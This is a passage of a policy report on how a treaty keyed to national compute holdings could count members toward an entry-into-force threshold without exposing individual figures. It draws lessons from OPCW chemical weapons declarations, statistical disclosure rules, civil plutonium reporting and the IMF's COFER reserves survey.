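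The disclosure probably did little harm. Other members already had a right to see the declaration, so only outsiders learned anything new. Among outsiders, South Korea would presumably worry most about North Korea, which has never joined the Convention, but by September 2010 the South Korean weapons had been gone for two years.

OPCW (2024) puts all declared stockpiles at 72,304 tonnes, so the unnamed state held less than 1 per cent. Readers could not have worked out so small an amount from the total if Russia and the United States had not allowed their own figures to be published beside it.

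### How statistical offices test a total

National statistical offices face the same problem whenever they publish the turnover of an industry with few companies. Experts from six of these offices wrote the second edition of CoE on SDC's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), a European guide to publishing statistics without exposing the people or firms behind them. Its chapter on tables of sums, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, gives a simple example. A sector produces goods worth 56,600 million euros, and two of its three subsectors account for 47,600 million and 8,002 million. If an office hides only the third figure, readers can subtract the other two from the total to get 998 million. Offices usually also hide one of the other two, so that readers can find only the sum of the two hidden figures. The 2008 summary omitted India's tonnage, which had the same effect, whether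 or not the OPCW intended it.

An office also has to decide whether a total is safe to publish. One common test is a minimum number of contributors, normally three. If there is one contributor, the total is that company's figure, and if there are two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three, none can calculate another's figure exactly unless it already knows the third's.

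This test does not account for the size of each contributor. The handbook gives the example of a hypothetical region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99 per cent of the turnover. The region's total passes the test easily, but it is also a very good estimate of the largest company's turnover.

The p% rule deals with this problem. Call the total X, the largest contribution x₁ and the second largest x₂. The office may publish the total only if

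X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution, x₁, most closely because it can subtract the most from the total, X. It calculates X − x₂, which is an upper limit on x₁. This estimate is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, the sum of everyone else's contributions. The rule requires this error to be at least p per cent of x₁. The percentage error is at least as large for any other contributor acting alone, or for any other target.

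Each office chooses its own p. The handbook's examples include values of about 5, 10 and 25, and it advises offices to keep their own value secret, because anyone who knew it could use a published total to infer a minimum for the smaller contributions. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* includes both tests among the rules of Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

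The remainder of 1,668 tonnes passes the three-contributor test but does badly on the p% rule. India and the unnamed state are the two largest contributors, so only Albania's 15 tonnes, about 1.5 per cent of India's 1,051, obscure their figures. India knew its own tonnage, so it could have estimated the unnamed state's stockpile to within 3 per cent even without Albania's figure.

### Running totals and final totals

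In the five-state example, suppose the secretariat announces the running total after each ratification to show how close the treaty is to taking effect. It publishes 90, 140, 200, 370 and 970. Readers who know the order of ratification can work out every state's figure from these totals, even though the secretariat published no individual declarations. The first total is C's 90, and subtracting each total from the next gives 50 for E, 60 for D, 170 for B and 600 for A.

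States could hide some of this by depositing their instruments together. If C, D and E join on the same day, the public learns only that they hold 200 units between them. Joining with B would hide less about A, because the total would rise by 770 units, only 28 per cent more than A holds, and each of the two could calculate the other's holding exactly.

Publishing only the final total of 970 is much safer. A can subtract its own 600 and learn that the other four hold 370 together, but not how much each holds. How much the others learn about A depends on how many of them share their figures.

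| Who does the subtraction | Highest possible figure for A | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the treaty | 970 | 62% |
| B alone | 800 | 33% |
| B and C | 710 | 18% |
| B, C and D | 650 | 8% |
| B, C, D and E | 600 | None |

The p% test divides 200 by 600, which gives B's error of 33 per cent. The total would pass with any of the handbook's example values for p. It also meets the usual minimum of three contributors, but protecting A against all four of the others would require at least six.

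Statistical offices seldom set the minimum that high. The handbook describes a coalition of companies as rather unlikely, and an office usually cannot know which companies might pool their data. But allied governments already share intelligence, and negotiators know who the allies are. If B, C, D and E were allies, A would have to assume that publishing the total of 970 would reveal its figure to them.

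B might not need their help. The basic p% rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller states, but the handbook also describes a version that allows for prior knowledge. Suppose B's analysts can estimate the combined holdings of C, D and E to within 20 per cent. The true figure is 200, so they are wrong by at most 40 units. B can then place A between 560 and 640, which reduces the error from 33 per cent to less than 7 per cent.

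If the secretariat announced only that the total had reached 800 units, the four other states could still combine their figures, which add up to 370, and learn that A holds at least 430. They would not learn an upper limit on A's holdings.

### When two states hold most of the compute

A total gives less protection when two states dominate. Suppose the largest member holds 75 per cent of the total compute, the second 15 per cent and the rest 10 per cent, which is close to published estimates for the United States, China and everyone else. The p% test divides the rest's share by the largest member's, which gives 10/75, or 13 per cent. An office would publish this total if it set p at 10, but not if it set p at 25.

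The state with 15 can subtract its own holding from the total of 100 and conclude that the leader holds no more than 85. If it can also estimate the smaller states' combined 10 to within 20 per cent, it can place the leader between 73 and 77. The leader learns less, because subtracting its own 75 shows only that the second state holds at most 25. Publication therefore exposes the leader most, and the second state, which is the most likely to be its main rival, is best placed to use the total.

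Changing the balance between the two leaders would not help much, because the test gives a result between 11 and 22 per cent as long as they hold 90 per cent between them. Adding more small states would help only if they brought a substantial amount of compute, since the leaders' protection depends on how much compute the smaller members hold, not on how many members there are.

The protection also depends on the smaller states keeping their own figures private. If all of them published, the two leaders could calculate each other's holdings exactly. The smaller states may have little reason to keep their figures private, and some may want to advertise their investments. A treaty could forbid members to publish, but governments would probably resist a ban on describing their own industries.

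Statistical offices sometimes ask contributors to consent to a risky publication. The p% test then protects only those who have not consented. If the state with 75 agreed, the test would compare the remaining 10 with the second state's 15 and give 67 per cent. If only the second state agreed, the result would stay at 13 per cent. The result therefore depends on the consent of the state with 75, which has the most to lose by agreeing.

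Rounding is easier to agree on. If the OPCW had rounded its tonnages to the nearest hundred, the remainder would have appeared to fall from 1,700 tonnes in 2008 to 1,600 in 2009, and nobody could have found India's last 15.551 tonnes from the difference. A compute treaty could also round its total, or not publish one. Rounding would matter most if the treaty required a new count every year, as the HNS Protocol does, because rivals could otherwise compare each exact total with the previous one. If only one state had joined or expanded in the meantime, the difference would be that state's figure.

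## Reporting in bands: chemical plants and civil plutonium

States can also report bands instead of exact figures. The secretariat then has no exact figures to leak, but its staff have to decide from the bands alone whether the total has reached the threshold.

Two existing regimes let governments report imprecise figures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report some chemical production in ranges that get wider as output grows. Under guidelines from 1998, nine governments agreed to publish their civil plutonium holdings to the nearest 100 kilograms, whether they hold one tonne or a hundred. Neither regime checks a combined total against a threshold, but their bands would give quite different results in such a check.

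### Ranges for chemical plants

The Convention's Schedule 3 lists toxic chemicals and weapons ingredients that industry makes in large quantities. Manufacturers use one of them, phosgene, to make plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. States must declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. They must also list larger producers of ordinary organic chemicals, with extra detail if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Part VIII of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the reporting ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals, and Part IX sets those for the other organic chemicals.

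| What the declaration covers | Ranges for yearly production (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Each Schedule 3 chemical at a site | 30 to 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; above 100,000 |
| Other organic chemicals, whole site | Under 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |
| Organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, each plant | Under 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |

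These ranges give the secretariat enough information to choose sites for inspection. Inspectors then check that the activities match what the state declared and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they can do this without knowing whether a site made 20,000 tonnes or 80,000.

The Convention requires each member to declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the country produced, imported and exported, as separate national totals that are not calculated from the ranges sites report. OPCW (2022), a handbook on declarations, allows states to give these totals in kilotonnes. As with HNS cargo, if a country has only one producer, the national total reveals that producer's output even though its site reports only a range.

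Part VIII also lists what the secretariat must send other members on request, including each site's name, owner and address and the names of its chemicals. The production range is not on the list, but it is unclear how far this keeps the range confidential, because the Confidentiality Annex gives members a general right to see one another's declarations.

### What the chemical industry wanted

Chemical companies lobbied throughout the negotiations to limit what they would have to report. Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle, according to Greco, and their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In June 1991 they submitted a joint paper on verification.

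The US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report for Congress, describes chemical companies' main worry, which is that the more information a treaty requests, the greater the risk that somebody will disclose a trade secret, deliberately or not. A competitor who knows a plant's exact output can estimate its market share and spare capacity. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a legal briefing for American companies, puts the loss of trade secrets first among their concerns. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations, whose members represent about 80 per cent of world chemical production, was still asking for rules that protected confidential business information.

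Companies also wanted less paperwork. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended simple tick-box forms. It expected particular trouble for firms that make small batches to order, because they must declare next year's production and often cannot predict it. Ranges help with both secrecy and paperwork. A firm that plans to make 300 tonnes and ends up making 800 is still in the range it declared.

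### Civil plutonium to the nearest 100 kilograms

Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and this separated plutonium can be used in new fuel or in weapons. In December 1992 the IAEA began holding meetings of the countries with the largest civil stocks, which were worried about the growing amounts and about material from dismantled warheads. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004), these countries chose to negotiate among themselves, while the IAEA provided a meeting place and published the results.

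The outcome was a set of national policies rather than a treaty. Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States each sent the IAEA a diplomatic note with the same guidelines attached. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) reproduces them. Each government promised an annual statement of its separated plutonium in four categories, such as material in store at reprocessing plants and material in finished fuel. Governments round each category to the nearest 100 kilograms and report amounts under 50 kilograms as "less than 50 kg". For plutonium still in spent fuel, they round to the nearest 1,000 kilograms, and the cut-off is 500 kilograms.

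The table gives the amount of separated plutonium located in each country at the end of 2024. The figures come from *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), by Japan's Cabinet Office, and *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

| State | Separated civil plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 |
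| France | 113.7 |
| Russia | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 |
| Germany | 0.0 |
| Belgium | Not zero, but under 0.05 in any category |
| Switzerland | Under 0.002 |
| China | No report |

Rounding conceals almost nothing about the large holders. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* rounds to the nearest 100 kilograms, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the British total of 140.9 tonnes. The same rule conceals more about Belgium, because readers can't tell whether the country has 1 kilogram or 49 in a category.

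Rounding errors accumulate slowly as entries are added. Japan's four rounded entries for the end of 2025 are 3.8, 3.3, 2.8 and 0.1 tonnes, which sum to 10.0 tonnes. The true total of 9.911 tonnes is public because Japan's Cabinet Office publishes the country's holdings to the kilogram, in more detail than the guidelines require.

The form also deals with plutonium held outside its owner's country. Compute reporting would face the same problem, since companies often own or rent chips abroad. Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, but 35.8 tonnes were in the United Kingdom and France. Governments therefore report what is on their territory, with separate entries for foreign-owned material and for their own material abroad. If the United Kingdom counted by location and Japan by ownership, about 21.7 tonnes would appear in both totals.

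### China stops reporting

China sent its last declaration on 18 September 2017, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The declaration covered holdings at the end of 2016, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts at 40.9 kilograms. By 2 March 2026 China had filed no declarations for 2017 to 2024, and in August Japan's Cabinet Office still listed China's 2024 holdings as "Unreported".

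China had missed years before. The Institute for Science and International Security found no declarations for 1997 or 1999, when China had no separated civil plutonium to report. The first stock China declared was 13.8 kilograms at the end of 2010, according to the panel's *Countries* page. The guidelines would have let it report "less than 50 kg" for both 2010 and 2016, so rounding could have hidden that its stock had tripled. China gave more precise figures anyway before it stopped reporting.

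The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, notes that China had begun to expand its capacity to produce plutonium shortly before then. It estimates that plutonium from civil plants could in principle supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that China stopped reporting because its figures were about to become militarily significant. Rounding the figures to 100 kilograms would not have hidden growth on that scale.

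Other states have also been late. The United States filed no report for 2023, although its 2024 report includes some figures for that year. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the other governments can do little about a missing report. A compute treaty could leave a state out of the count until it reported, which would at least keep its old figures from counting towards the threshold.

### How to certify a threshold from bands

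Suppose each state reports a band with a lower edge L and an upper edge U, and the threshold is T. The secretariat adds up the edges:

- If the lower edges sum to at least T, the states have met the threshold.
- If the upper edges sum to less than T, they have not.
- Otherwise the answer is undetermined.

The negotiators also need to specify which band each edge value belongs to. Under the chemical ranges, a site that makes exactly 200 tonnes fits both "30 to 200" and "200 to 1,000". Here each band includes its lower edge but not its upper one.

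In the five-state example, suppose the treaty uses bands of 50–100, 100–250, 250–500 and 500–1,000 units. The threshold is 800.

| State | Actual holding | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 500 | 1,000 |
| B | 170 | 100 | 250 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 970 | 750 | 1,550 |

The states hold 970 units, well above the threshold, but the secretariat can certify only that they hold at least 750. Before A ratifies, the secretariat knows the threshold has not been met, because the upper edges of the other four states' bands sum to 550. A's ratification should bring the treaty into force, but once A ratifies, the secretariat can't tell from the bands whether the threshold has been met. A's band alone accounts for 500 of the 800 units between the lowest and highest possible totals.

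If A's band started at 550 or above, the lower edges would sum to at least 800 and the secretariat could certify the threshold.

### Why the largest holder has to reveal the most

The states hold 170 units more than they need, so together they can hide at most 170. The amount a state hides is its actual holding minus the lower edge of its band. A hides 100 units, B 70, C 40, D 10 and E none, for a total of 220, which is 50 over the limit.

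In this case B could supply the missing 50 instead of A, as A would no doubt prefer. If B reported a band of 150–250, the lower edges would also add up to 800.

But A has to show that it holds at least 430 units, even if B, C, D and E all give exact figures. Any one of the smaller states could report nothing if the other four gave exact figures, because those four would still hold at least 800 units between them. A has to reveal more as the margin above the threshold shrinks. With a threshold of 950, the lower edge of A's band would have to be at least 580, less than 4 per cent below its true holding.

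Bands that widen with size, like the chemical ranges, therefore give the most privacy to the state whose figure matters most to the total. Fixed rounding, like the plutonium rule, gives that state the least privacy in proportion to its holding. If the five states rounded to the nearest 50 units, A would report 600, B 150, C 100, and D and E 50 each. Each figure could be 25 units too high, so the holdings must total at least 575 + 125 + 75 + 25 + 25 = 825, and the secretariat could certify the threshold. However, A would have revealed its holding to within about 4 per cent, while E's could be anything from 25 to 75.

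### Narrower bands, lower edges and exact figures

Negotiators could keep bands that grow with size but make them narrower. If the top of every band is at most r times its bottom, the true total is always less than r times the sum of the lower edges, so certification is guaranteed once the states together hold r times the threshold. The widest bands in the example have a ratio of 2.5, which guarantees certification only at 2,000 units. A ratio of 1.2 would guarantee it at 960, and the five states would pass wherever their holdings fell within the bands.

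They could also narrow only the top bands, for example by dividing 500–1,000 at 550 and 700. A would then report 550–700. Whether A would agree depends partly on what its rivals already know. If foreign analysts put A at 480 to 720 units, they learn very little from a band of 500–1,000, but a band of 550–700 narrows their range by almost 40 per cent.

A might find it easier to report only a minimum. The secretariat can certify that states have met a threshold without knowing an upper limit, so A could report "at least 550" and not reveal whether it held 600 units or 2,000. The top band in the chemical ranges is open-ended in the same way. Once A had joined, the secretariat could no longer certify that the states had fallen short, but this matters little for entry into force, because no certificate is needed for the treaty to stay out of force. A minimum may also be easier to verify, because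 A could show inspectors evidence for 550 units and keep the rest of its data centres closed to them.

Negotiators could also define the threshold as a sum of the bands' lower edges, which would leave no undetermined cases. The treaty would take effect when that sum reached, say, 750 units. But the negotiators would have less control over how much compute the treaty covered when it began. With the bands in the example, the true total could be anywhere from 750 to almost 1,550 units.

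Finally, the treaty could require exact figures only from the largest holders. If A reported 600 and the others kept their bands, the lower edges would sum to 850. The count would then be reliable, and the four smaller states would not have to report anything more. But A would lose the protection of a band and would presumably insist that only the secretariat see its figure.

### Band edges and changes over time

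Band edges give states and companies a reason to adjust their figures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical is open to routine inspection, so a company that wants to avoid inspectors has a reason to stop at 195. The 30-tonne limit for declarations creates a similar incentive. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, shows that this limit applies to the whole site, so a company can't avoid declaring by splitting production among plants at one address, though splitting it between two addresses might work.

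With a compute threshold, the incentive could work in either direction. Suppose the treaty takes effect when the lower edges sum to 800. The example states' lower edges sum to 750, and state C holds 90 units. If C buys ten more, it enters the 100–250 band, its lower edge rises by 50 and the treaty takes effect. State A could add 399 units without changing the sum. A government that wanted the treaty would therefore look for a state just below an edge, and one that wanted to delay it might keep its own holdings there.

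False reports have a larger effect for the same reason. If C held 90 units but claimed 100, it would add 10 units to an exact total but 50 to a total of lower edges. A state near an edge could also rent capacity abroad shortly before the reporting date, or argue for a more generous conversion of its older chips into chip-equivalents. Inspectors would have to measure most carefully near the edges, where a state could prove its band only by revealing nearly its exact figure.

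Repeated reports reveal more than a single one. When B moves from the 100–250 band to the 250–500 band, readers learn that it has just passed 250. If they also know that B's holdings grow by at most 50 per cent a year, they can place it between 250 and 375, a range half as wide as the new band. The date of an earlier move also lets them estimate B's growth rate. Suppose B entered the 100–250 band in the 2028 report and the 250–500 band in the 2030 report. Its holdings grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the two crossings, which were one to three years apart, so average growth was between 36 and 150 per cent a year.

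Wider bands make such moves rarer but certification harder. For entry into force, the simplest protection is to count once and request no further reports. A treaty that needs yearly figures could let the secretariat see each state's band and announce only whether the sum of the lower edges still reaches the threshold.

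## The IMF's currency reserves survey: publishing only a world total

If states give the secretariat exact figures, it never has to answer "undetermined", as it sometimes must with bands, but every state has to trust the secretariat's staff. The closest working example is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) survey in which central banks report which currencies they hold in reserve. Only four IMF employees may see a country's answers, and the IMF publishes nothing more detailed than world totals.

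The survey had 147 reporters in August 2026, according to its web page, the IMF's *Currency Composition of Official Foreign Exchange Reserves (COFER)*. Taking part is voluntary, except for countries that have signed up to SDDS Plus, an IMF data standard. These countries must report and let the IMF name them as participants.

### What central banks report, and why it is sensitive

Reserves are the foreign deposits, bonds and other claims that a country can use to pay foreign bills or support its own currency in a crisis. Each quarter, the reporters convert their holdings into US dollars and state how much they have in each of eight currencies and in all others combined. The IMF adds up these amounts and publishes the world totals at the end of the following quarter. COFER keeps each country's mix of currencies confidential, but the size of a country's reserves is usually public.

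Central banks regard the currency mix of their reserves as sensitive for market or political reasons, as Prasad explains in *Has the dollar lost ground as the dominant international currency?* (2019). If traders knew that a large holder was moving out of dollars, they could sell first and leave it with a worse price. China had reserves of about $3.1 trillion in 2019, so moving even 1 per cent of them into another currency would have meant selling $31 billion. China's holdings were also politically sensitive because they helped to finance American budget deficits while Washington was criticising Chinese trade policy.

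Investors also watch the world totals. Central Banking's *Dollar's share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) reported from the IMF's second-quarter figures that a rise in euro holdings had reduced the dollar's share. Brad Setser and Alex Etra, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), write that people search each release for signs that the world is leaving the dollar. They think this attention is excessive and that a move from 56.5 to 57 per cent hardly matters. The totals are also three months old when they appear, so most releases probably have little effect on prices, whereas a single large country's figures would be far more useful to a trader.

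The IMF gives its staff access to country figures on a "need-to-know basis", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2016), a paper for the IMF's statistics committee, mentions "stringent security procedures" without describing them. It adds that other IMF staff receive only totals, so an IMF economist who studies China's reserves works from the same COFER figures as the public.

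### Withholding names and subtotals

For years the IMF would not even disclose which countries reported. Prasad, who worked there in the 1990s and wrote the annual report's appendix on reserves, asked colleagues which countries were missing from the data, and they refused to say. The IMF later put reserves of unknown composition in a separate "unallocated" category but still did not name the countries.

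Publishing only a world total did not protect the largest holders. Unallocated reserves peaked at $5.46 trillion at the end of 2013, or 47 per cent of the world's reserves. China and Saudi Arabia together held $4.55 trillion at the time, and their reserves had grown along with the unallocated total since 2001. Few other countries held enough to account for the unallocated amount, so Prasad could identify these two as the likely non-reporters.

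The secrecy also made the totals harder to judge, because readers did not know which countries they covered. On 30 September 2015 the IMF published its first list of participants, which it had announced as a step towards transparency (IMF, 2015). According to the IMF's *Update on Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2015), 96 of the 146 reporters had agreed to be on the list. Central Banking's *IMF reveals Cofer submitters but scraps advanced-emerging breakdown* described the other 50 as having refused, though the IMF said only that 96 had agreed. The list grew to 97 names in 2016 and had no more than that in 2019.

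With the same release, the IMF stopped publishing separate totals for advanced economies and for emerging and developing ones. It cited the risk of residual disclosure, since subtracting known figures from a group's total leaves fewer unknown figures when the group is smaller.

The change also suited China, which openly joined the survey in that release. Its entry would have stood out much more in a total for emerging economies than in a world total. Marc to Market (2015), currency analyst Marc Chandler's blog, noted the next day that the change made China's currency mix harder to estimate.

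Without the split, readers can no longer tell from COFER whether rich or poorer countries began a move out of the dollar. In December 2025 the IMF also removed the subtotals it had already published, going back to 2000.

### China reports in instalments

If China had reported all its reserves at once, readers could have worked out its currency mix by comparing the world totals before and after. The IMF therefore agreed to let it report gradually. Business Standard's *China begins disclosing reserves portfolio to IMF* quotes the IMF as saying that China had reported part of a "representative portfolio" and would reach full coverage in two to three years.

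Chandler nevertheless estimated from the published totals that China had reported around $550 billion. In the quarter when China joined, unallocated reserves fell by $580 billion and reserves of known composition rose by $605 billion. Reported dollar holdings rose by $363 billion, which implies about $567 billion if China held the average share of dollars, about 64 per cent. The other currencies' totals suggested that China held a smaller share than average in euros and larger shares in sterling, Canadian dollars and Australian dollars.

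Instalments hide little if each has the same currency mix as the whole portfolio, because a single instalment then reveals the mix. Prasad thinks it "highly unlikely" that China's instalments were representative, and suspects that China reported its dollars first. Prasad also found a similar fall in unallocated reserves in early 2014, which looks like a trial run that attracted little notice. The later instalments were regular, with unallocated reserves falling by $289 billion, $279 billion, $278 billion and $366 billion in the four quarters of 2016 (IMF 2017).

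If Prasad is right, this protection distorted the world figures for several years. The dollar's share of reported reserves was 61 to 62 per cent between 2009 and 2012, rose to 66 per cent in early 2015 and fell back to 62 per cent by late 2018. Prasad concludes that the fall, which news reports treated as evidence of the dollar's decline, probably resulted from the way countries had phased in their reports. Outsiders cannot confirm this. In Chandler's figures, the dollar's share fell from 64.12 to 63.75 per cent in the quarter when China openly joined. That does not obviously fit a country reporting its dollars first, although a weaker dollar may explain some of the fall.

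### Smoothing when a country joins or leaves

Published totals can reveal as much about a country when it stops reporting as when it starts. Suppose the reporting countries hold 100 units of reserves, 57 of them in dollars. Country X, publicly known to hold 10 units, stops reporting, and the next totals show 90 units, 54 of them in dollars. If nothing else has changed, X held 3 of its 10 units, or 30 per cent, in dollars.

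To prevent this, IMF staff used statistical methods to spread such changes over time, mainly for countries with large reserves or an unusual mix (Kwende and Nephew, 2025, *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF's COFER Data*). In the example, they might have removed X's holdings over several quarters so that readers never saw the whole drop at once.

The published totals for that period were deliberately inaccurate. Kwende and Nephew acknowledge that smoothing could conceal real patterns or exaggerate trends "where there would otherwise be none". They do not identify the countries involved, so readers cannot correct for the smoothing.

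### Estimating the missing countries

In December 2025 the IMF replaced the unallocated category with estimates going back to 2000. It finds each non-reporting country's total reserves, usually from another IMF database, and then assigns the country a mix of currencies based on the countries that report.

The 27 countries that issue the main reserve currencies form a separate group, because they don't hold their own currency as reserves. IMF staff sort the other reporters into six groups according to whether they hold more or less than the world average in dollars, in euros and in everything else. If a country has never reported, staff assign it the average mix of the group it most resembles. They choose that group using data on trade, finance and political ties, and their own judgement.

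If a country stops reporting, the IMF uses its last known mix for four quarters. After that, a country with less than 2 per cent of world reserves, about $260 billion, moves to its group's average. Larger countries move more slowly. For a large country with an unusual mix, each new estimate combines 80 per cent of the previous estimate with 20 per cent of the group's average:

new share = 0.8 × previous share + 0.2 × group average

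If X were a large holder that last reported 30 per cent of its reserves in dollars, and its group averaged 60 per cent, the IMF would use 36 per cent for X in the first quarter of this stage, 40.8 per cent in the second and about 57 per cent by the tenth. The world total would never show a sudden change that revealed X's currency mix.

The new method reduced unallocated reserves from $919 billion, or 7.1 per cent of the world total, to zero. The table shows how the published shares for the second quarter of 2025 changed.

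| Currency | Old share (%) | New share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 56.32 | 57.12 |
| Euro | 21.13 | 20.12 |
| Japanese yen | 5.57 | 5.76 |
| Pound sterling | 4.83 | 4.71 |
| Chinese renminbi | 2.12 | 1.98 |

The dollar's share changed by 0.8 points without any central bank buying or selling anything. That is more than the half-point move to which Setser and Etra think analysts give too much weight. The IMF estimated much more of the total for earlier years, up to 46.8 per cent at the end of 2013. It now publishes the share of reserves it has estimated, but not how it classified each country.

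Estimation protects countries better because outsiders no longer have an unallocated total to match with China or Saudi Arabia. Outsiders could draw wrong conclusions even from the old total. After Saudi Arabia joined an IMF data standard in September 2019, Prasad expected unallocated reserves to fall soon, but they were higher in 2025 than in 2019, when they were about $690 billion.

Some of the unallocated amount came from differences between countries' totals in COFER and in the other database, rather than from missing data. Often one of the figures was out of date. When a country's COFER total was higher, the IMF recorded a negative unallocated amount. Once the IMF stopped forcing the databases to agree, its figure for world reserves in the second quarter of 2025 was $51 billion (0.4 per cent) lower. That difference is harmless in a statistic, but a treaty secretariat with two conflicting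 records of a state's chips would have to settle which was right if the total was close to the threshold.

### What outsiders can still work out

Many central banks publish the currency mix of their reserves, so outsiders can try to work out the combined mix of the others by subtracting the published figures from the world total. In *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves*, Goldberg and Hannaoui (2026) collected public figures for 72 countries, which covered over 90 per cent of the reserves with a known mix in 2015. By 2020 the figures for China, India and Nigeria were missing.

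Goldberg and Hannaoui did not know how far the dollar's share had fallen for the 72 countries as a group, so they tried three assumptions. If it had fallen by 4 points, the combined dollar share of the missing three must have fallen by about 5 points. A group decline of 6.8 points, as in COFER, implied a drop of 11 points for the missing three, and a group decline of 9 points implied a drop of 16.

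Isolating China's figure required a further assumption about India and Nigeria. Given the 6.8-point fall, China's dollar share would have dropped by 13.1 points if India's and Nigeria's shares had stayed the same, but by only 2.5 points if those two countries had sold all their dollars.

China's own published dollar shares, 58 per cent for 2014 and 55 per cent for 2019, suggest a fall of 3 points rather than 13.1, though over a slightly different period. Subtraction was therefore much less reliable here than with the OPCW's tonnages, where it gave the unnamed state's stockpile to within about 1 per cent. The OPCW's totals were exact and covered a known list of states, whereas COFER's list is incomplete and exchange rates change the dollar value of reserves even when nobody trades.

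Having 147 reporters is not enough by itself to protect individual figures, because reserves are almost as unevenly distributed as compute. China held over a quarter of the world's reserves in 2023, and the smallest 90 per cent of holders had less than a quarter between them. The IMF has therefore had to blur the data as well as hide the entries.

### What happened when the IMF asked for wider access

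A related IMF survey, SEFER (Survey of Securities Held as Foreign Exchange Reserves), asks which countries' securities central banks hold. Five IMF staff can see the individual answers. Analysts elsewhere in the IMF wanted more detail, so the statisticians first tried to produce regional subtotals for internal use.

Attempts to produce regional tables failed because some regions had too few large reporters, according to the IMF's *Update on Reserves-Related Initiatives* (2014). Even for other IMF staff, the statisticians could not find a table that was useful and still kept each country's data confidential.

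They then asked 127 economies for consent to show the individual figures to up to six more people, two from each of three departments.

| Reply | By September 2015 | By September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, for past and future data | 22 | 24 |
| Yes, for future data only | 1 | 1 |
| No | 4 | 5 |
| No reply | 100 | 97 |

Most of the economies that replied agreed, but the 22 that had accepted in full by 2015 were only 17 per cent of those the IMF had asked. The IMF did not treat silence as consent and postponed its decision until more replies arrived. The committee papers do not name the economies that refused, so those economies could be minor holders or some of the largest. In an earlier survey in 2012, six of 33 respondents objected to wider access.

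Countries were more willing to allow subtotals. In a third survey, INFER, which covered the types of asset in reserves, 34 of 35 respondents let the IMF compile regional figures for its own staff. When the IMF repeated this plan in its 2014 invitation letters, about 90 economies sent their data and none objected.

These replies suggest that a compute treaty should set at the start how many people may see each state's figures. State A might agree to let four officials see its figure of 600 units, but the secretariat could not count on its consent to a fifth. The IMF also let countries accept wider access to future data while keeping the old promise for data they had already supplied. A treaty would need the same rule, so that later members could not open old declarations.

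### How far a compute treaty could follow COFER

China's participation is the most encouraging part of the precedent. A large and secretive holder of reserves agreed to give sensitive figures to a small international staff, though only after staying out for years and negotiating special terms. But at the time, China also wanted the IMF to include the renminbi in the basket of currencies that sets the value of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, and Chandler thought joining the survey would help.

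But China was hiding only the currency composition of its reserves, whose size was already public, whereas a compute treaty would have to keep the size itself confidential. States would also presumably be less willing to hand over a figure that bears on military capacity than a breakdown of reserves by currency.

A reluctant country can stay out of COFER or report only part of its reserves, and the IMF can estimate the rest. A treaty secretariat could not estimate missing figures for a ratifying state. If A ratified but declared nothing, an official's estimate of 600 units would decide whether five governments were legally bound, and any of them could reasonably dispute that estimate. Under the HNS Protocol, a state that misses a report drops out of the count.

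An error in COFER has almost no legal consequences. Reserves count for a sixth of each currency's weight in the SDR basket, but the IMF reviews the basket only every five years, and an error of one percentage point in a currency's share of reserves would change its weight by about a sixth of a point. With a treaty threshold, by contrast, a difference of one unit in the total can determine whether the treaty is in force.

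For the same reason, the secretariat could not add a large holder's figure to the total in stages. Suppose the other four states held 370 units and the secretariat added A's 600 in six quarterly instalments of 100. The total would be 770 in the fourth quarter and would not pass the threshold of 800 until the fifth. The treaty would take effect a year late, although the states had met the condition on the day A ratified. The secretariat could still round or delay any total it published for information, as long as it used the true figures for the certificate.

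Neither the IMF's papers nor the outside studies of COFER described above mention a leak of a country's figures. This is only weak evidence that the four-person rule works, because the IMF might not announce a leak, and anyone who obtained China's figures could make more money by trading on them quietly than by publishing them.

Nobody outside the IMF can check its arithmetic, either. They can compare the totals with what central banks publish, but they cannot add up the entries as governments can for the HNS Protocol. This mattered in the 1990s, when the IMF published a currency breakdown for all the world's reserves. Prasad came to understand that the statisticians had estimated the figures for countries that did not report. By Prasad's account, the IMF stopped doing this only in the early 2000s, when the missing reserves had become too large to estimate.

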